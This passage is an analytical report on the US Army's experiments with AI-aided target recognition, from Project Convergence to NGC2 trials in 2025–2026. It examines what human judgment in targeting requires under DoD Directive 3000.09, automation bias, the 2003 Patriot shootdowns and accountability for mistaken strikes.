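The 2021 experiment was far larger, with about 7,000 people and 107 technologies, including equipment from the other services. Breaking Defense reported that Murray had expected a shared picture of the battlefield to be the easiest part, but it turned out to be the hardest. An Army analyst told Thompson that the sensors were detecting targets "without too many false positives or false negatives." This statement, which includes no figures, is about the closest the public accounts come to a recognition result. The 2022 experiment added allied forces, and in its account the U.S. Army stresses connectivity and data management.

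During Project Convergence Capstone 4 in March 2024, Alex Miller, a technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, said data was reaching weapons crews two orders of magnitude, or 100 times, faster than at the first experiment, according to Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024). That speedup would reduce the 20 seconds of 2020 to a fifth of a second, but Miller described processes that had gone from minutes to seconds. He must have been measuring something else or starting from a slower baseline.

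Miller gave part of the credit for the shorter sensor-to-shooter time to simpler procedures, including not classifying information more highly than necessary, so that soldiers could send it to allies without a person relaying it. The Army also replaced slides and dashboards with a shared task board. Changes like these can save a lot of time without improving recognition, so a shorter sensor-to-shooter time is not by itself evidence of good AI.

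TITAN, meanwhile, became a product. The Army awarded Palantir, a software company, $178 million for ten prototypes in 2024, and Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks* (2026) reported a further order in September 2026. Neither report mentions whether Prometheus is part of TITAN.

At Capstone 5 in March 2025, soldiers tried an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new shared data and software system for commanders. *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence* (Heininger, 2025) calls this a "proof of principle." The Army then gave prototypes to two divisions for a longer series of trials.

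### Training on old range vehicles

The 4th Infantry Division added aided target recognition to its NGC2 prototype in November 2025, during the Ivy Sting 2 exercise. Soldiers and contractors spent a week training models to recognize "hulks," old vehicles on the range that the Army uses for target practice. In Breaking Defense's *'That's a tank'* (2025), Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said that when the software identified a hulk as a tank, the identification generated a fire mission. He said a person would review the result.

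ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), a vendor's account, reports that a Ghost-X drone streamed video over a network made by Anduril, a defense technology company. Soldiers and industry staff had used software from another company, Striveworks, to train models that searched the video for T-72 tanks.

The trial showed that a division could train a model and connect it to its artillery in about a week. The recognition task was easy because the hulks don't move or hide, and the software seems to have looked for the same wrecks on the same range where the team had trained it. Good results there would be weak evidence that it could find a tank under trees in another country. Ellis acknowledged some of these limits, saying that the system was good at identifying one target and that the next step was to have it tell several apart. He expected the software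 to make the division faster but could not say by how much.

### Capstone 6 and the decision to expand

In July 2026 the division took NGC2 to Fort Irwin, California, for Capstone 6, a ten-day experiment against a live opposing force. This was a much harder test of the command system than Yuma. The desert heat shut down equipment, connections failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). Soldiers valued the live map of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. Ellis also said the shared view of friendly and enemy positions "really worked," according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026).

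On July 29 the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale, beginning with the headquarters of I Corps in Washington state. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized." In the same release, the Army credited NGC2 with shortening the path from detection to engagement but gave no times. Officials told DefenseScoop that some components might not go forward.

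This does not show that the Army decided to expand automated recognition. For *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), DefenseScoop interviewed more than half a dozen soldiers about their drones, and they described identifying targets by eye from the video feed. Some drones could track a target automatically, but operators still had to identify it. Anduril said its Bolt-M drone was connected to NGC2, but none of the soldiers interviewed said that the drones they tested were. Recognition software may have been running elsewhere in the division, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the November models had learned to tell several targets apart. When DefenseScoop asked about NGC2's capabilities and limits in August, the Army Test and Evaluation Command was still working on its results and had nothing to share.

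None of the accounts of the November trial or Capstone 6 credits AI2C with the systems involved. They name the division, the Army's command-and-control acquisition office, and companies including Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Striveworks. People who trained at AI2C may have contributed to the software, but that would not make it AI2C's.

AI2C's own work on targeting included Shrike, drone software meant to support artillery fire. The center developed Shrike with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute between 2022 and 2025, tried it with Army units, and then distributed it without a formal fielding program.

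## What human judgment in targeting requires

The officials and developers who have described the Army's recognition software agree that a person stays in charge, but they differ on what that person decides. An operator might confirm that an object is a target, choose the weapon, or approve the shot. An operator could approve a shot at an object the software has labeled a tank without checking that it is one.

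### Which decision a person makes

Brig. Gen. Matthew Easley's 2019 description of the Task Force's image-search software was the least specific about the human role. He said the software would find tanks and people would act on what it found. People would control the weapon and decide whether to fire, but he did not mention anyone whose job was to check the identification. The Breaking Defense reporter added that it was "probably best to have a human double-check" before anyone fired.

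Lt. Col. Chris Lowrance was describing ATR-MCAS, a system without a weapon. In FedScoop's paraphrase, soldiers would keep "full control" over how they reacted, which could mean firing, hiding or taking another look. The software made the identification, although a soldier could check it by watching the live video.

Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman told C4ISRNET that during Project Convergence 2020, software identified and located the targets, and "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target." Operators also approved the weapon, and could accept FIRESTORM's choice with a few clicks. They only sometimes used a drone to check the software's identification.

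Shrike, AI2C's drone software for artillery, highlights targets and recommends firing solutions, and the operator makes one decision that covers both. Chad Hershberger, an engineer on the project, said the operator is there to "accept or reject the system's recommendation" (Mueller, 2025, *AI, drones help Soldiers speed up artillery missions*). An acceptance does not show whether the operator studied the vehicle or only glanced at the coordinates.

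The 4th Infantry Division's arrangement in late 2025 resembled Coffman's. According to the U.S. Army, the division's models recognized and nominated targets, and the commander reviewed the information before deciding whether to order a fire mission. In all these accounts, a person decides whether to fire. Identification is the decision most often given to software, even though it is the one software is most likely to get wrong in an unfamiliar place.

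### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main policy on human judgment in targeting is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate."

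This standard is looser than requiring a human in the loop, where a person must approve each engagement before it happens. The directive allows autonomous weapons, which attack without that approval. A commander can exercise judgment over such a weapon beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to use it. Most of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles.

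Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and the claim about past practice is also doubtful. Breaking Defense noted in its report on Easley that the military has for decades allowed the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defense systems to fire automatically at drones and missiles. The official's statement could be true only if "in the loop" includes the person who switched the system on.

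Aided recognition connected to a weapon normally counts as semi-autonomous. The software may find, track, identify and rank targets, and even time the shot, as long as an operator selects the individual targets or the specific group to attack. A specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. An operator who approves an attack on one T-72 in a drone's video is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead tells the system to attack any T-72 it finds in a valley, the weapon is autonomous and would usually need the senior review.

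Semi-autonomous weapons skip that review but must still go through realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Their controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. These requirements matter for human judgment because an operator who does not know how often the software is wrong has little basis for judging its output.

However, much of the work covered so far may fall outside the directive. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, which probably describes both ATR-MCAS's scouting vehicles and Easley's image search. Its definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a trial at Project Convergence would not need the approval required before fielding. A wrong label from an unarmed scout can still lead to a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes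 treating the software that connects these steps as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the software under the directive, but it would also require more reviews.

The directive also incorporates five principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. When C4ISRNET asked how the Army was applying them at Yuma, Coffman answered that a person stands between the software and the lethal decision. That answers only part of the question. Reliability, for example, calls for testing the software within explicit, well-defined uses, and having a person approve the final shot does not replace that testing.

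Allies use other wording. NATO's principles require "clear human responsibility," and in September 2025 a group of 42 states called for "meaningful human control," according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Like "appropriate levels," these phrases don't specify how much a person must know or check, though they sound firmer.

### The rules in late 2026

The American rules are under revision. In January 2026 the department, by then using the name Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) describes the strategy's decisive factors as speed, operational integration and accountable execution. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that another January policy required AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that this implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The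 2020 principles remain part of the 2023 directive, so their future depends partly on what replaces it.

On June 5, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline was September 3, but no new version appears to be public as of early December. The department may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide, but it may no longer be in force.

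The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable and to respect the chain of command, but it does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Correcting the software after a bad strike could satisfy that definition. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger that a rapid update posed to American and allied troops. He asked what would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment.

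It is uncertain whether the update will settle the terminology. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, and recommends tightening the existing definitions.

### The case for letting software look first

The strongest practical argument for aided recognition is the amount of imagery. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite pictures, writes that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the Cold War system handled in a year. No workforce could examine it all. Pierson wants machines to search first and people to make the judgments, as in hospitals where software marks possible tumors and a doctor makes the diagnosis. The comparison is fair for an analyst with time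 to think. It fits less well with a unit under fire, and it leaves out that an enemy may disguise targets to fool the software.

Recognition software may also keep soldiers out of danger, though this benefit comes mostly from sending an unmanned vehicle. Lowrance told FedScoop that ATR-MCAS would reduce the risk of soldiers "having to get out in front of danger." Coffman, quoted in *The most important thing the Army is doing* (Schauer, 2020), likewise wanted robots to do "the really dirty jobs." A soldier watching an unmanned vehicle's video from cover would be just as safe without the software, though probably slower and more tired.

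Fatigue is a problem for people who locate targets. Mueller describes an artillery observer who has to fix a target's position with a range finder, GPS, compass, map and protractor, then report it by radio, sometimes under fire. The U.S. Army reports that Joseph Welch, an Army acquisition official, expects target recognition and other AI tools to lower the "cognitive burden" on soldiers. Software could well make fewer errors than a frightened observer in fixing a target's position, but an accurate position does not help if a bulldozer has been mistaken for a military target.

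Software might also prevent some mistaken identifications. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome.

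Ramos nevertheless opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. A figure in a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to fire, and soldiers use context and behavior to tell which. The essay claims that AI "structurally" cannot do this, but its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because today's limits on recognition may not last. In the incident, several observers agreed and were still wrong. That does support the narrower point that adding a machine's high-confidence identification would have helped only if the machine had detected something they missed.

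### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose the Army keeps a person in the loop for every shot. How many mistakes remain depends on how well that person rejects false alerts. In the invented tank search, the software gave an analyst 45 true alerts and 100 false ones. An analyst who keeps 95% of the true alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones approves about 53 in total, 10 of them wrong:

wrong share = 10 / (42.75 + 10) ≈ 19%

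If the analyst rejects only half of the false alerts, 54% of the approvals are wrong. To bring that share down to 5%, the analyst would have to reject about 98% of the false alerts. The share also depends on how many false alerts the software produces. If bad weather triples them to 300, an analyst who still rejects 90% is being just as careful as before, but 41% of the approvals are wrong.

A person approves each target in every version, so having a human in the loop is a poor guide to the error rate. The arithmetic also depends on the analyst being able to tell a tank from a false alert. If the analyst and the software have only the same blurred image, a decoy that fools one may fool the other. Data from another sensor could help more than having the analyst check the same image again.

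### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, is a good reason to worry about the rejection rate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross accepted that AI analysis could help people make better decisions and protect civilians, but warned that relying on it too heavily could have the opposite effect.

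*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias, in which students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves. Some also followed wrong advice from the aid when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

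Both kinds of mistake can also occur in target recognition. An analyst could overlook a tank that the software did not mark, or approve a bulldozer that it marked as a target. The percentages do not apply here, because the participants were students watching gauges. A trained analyst looking at images might do better, or might do worse after several hours.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) used a task closer to the Army's. Its participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, identified aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it somewhat. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. This gives some support to the usual reply that training can reduce the problem, and AI2C has trained soldiers and civilians since 2020.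 But the study surveyed members of the public and compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it did not test whether a course would change anyone's behavior.

Pierson sees the opposite problem in intelligence agencies, where analysts still check images by hand even when models do better. Both problems can exist, because an analyst who is personally accountable for a report and has a day to write it has more reason to distrust the software than an artillery crew that expects return fire.

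The software also determines what the reviewer sees. The analyst in the tank search never looks at the five tanks that the software missed, however carefully they review the other alerts. The full-video view in ATR-MCAS partly addressed this problem. Its tanks-only view would be easier to use but would remove the surroundings that might reveal a mistake. Units could also have analysts inspect a random sample of unflagged images, which would at least let them estimate what the software misses.

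### Too little time to judge

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Supporters reply that faster software gives people more time. Coffman told Schauer that the commander who made the best use of AI and robotics would have an advantage in "decision space and time."

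Speed and judgment could improve together if commanders spent the saved minutes checking targets. At Project Convergence, however, the Army advertised a shorter time to the order to fire, and a commander who used the saved time to look again would have erased that gain. An experiment that also counted wrong approvals would better show whether judgment had improved along with speed.

The Air Force's DASH 2 experiment in August 2025 shows how much AI output a person may have to review. Over two weeks in Las Vegas, the Air Force compared teams using AI with human-only teams on battle management problems. The machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

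That is around 300 solutions per problem. A person reviewing one vendor's output as it arrived would have about 0.6 seconds for each solution. In practice, software would have to rank the options first, and the person would choose from the top few. Speed and quantity also don't measure whether the options were good. DASH 2 tested recommendations about what to do, so it is relevant to a program like FIRESTORM but not to whether software can recognize a tank.

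### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a U.S. Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The Patriot software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the jet's identification signal had probably failed and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew believed it was under attack and fired, so having a human in the loop added very little protection.

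On April 2 another Patriot unit shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, writes that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without a separate order. The operators controlled the system in principle, but seem not to have understood what their order would do.

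A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board task force, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. As in the tank search, real targets were so rare that even a low rate of misclassification could put friendly aircraft among the alerts.

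The two Patriot shootdowns are relevant to the approval step, where trained soldiers in a real war had a wrong label, a short deadline and no good way to check it. An artillery crew using recognition software could easily be in the same position, although it would usually have more time to assess a parked vehicle than an incoming missile. The shootdowns don't show how accurately a model recognizes vehicles in pictures, because Patriot classified radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path. Two cases are also too few to give an error rate for human review.

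### Who answers for a mistake

Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that nobody might be legally responsible when a fully autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. A commander might not have foreseen the attack, and programmers and manufacturers would be hard to prosecute or sue. The Pentagon's position, an official told NOTUS, is that responsibility lies with the human operator and the chain of command.

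For aided recognition, the Pentagon has the stronger argument in principle, because an identifiable person approves each attack. Ramos took responsibility in this way in 2009, when he immediately told a commander that the decision had been his. But Ramos knew the snipers and could ask them what they had seen. An operator who sees a box labelled "T-72" with a score of 0.87 may not know whether the model has ever been tested in snow, or that such a score often does not mean the model is right 87% of the time.

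Pierson reports that targeting needs finer distinctions than general analysis, such as telling a T-72 from a newer T-90, and that there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty. Without such guidance, an investigator would struggle to decide whether an operator who approved a wrong target had been careless or had reasonably relied on the equipment. The Army could make this easier by recording what the operator saw, how long the operator had, and how the model had performed in tests under similar conditions.
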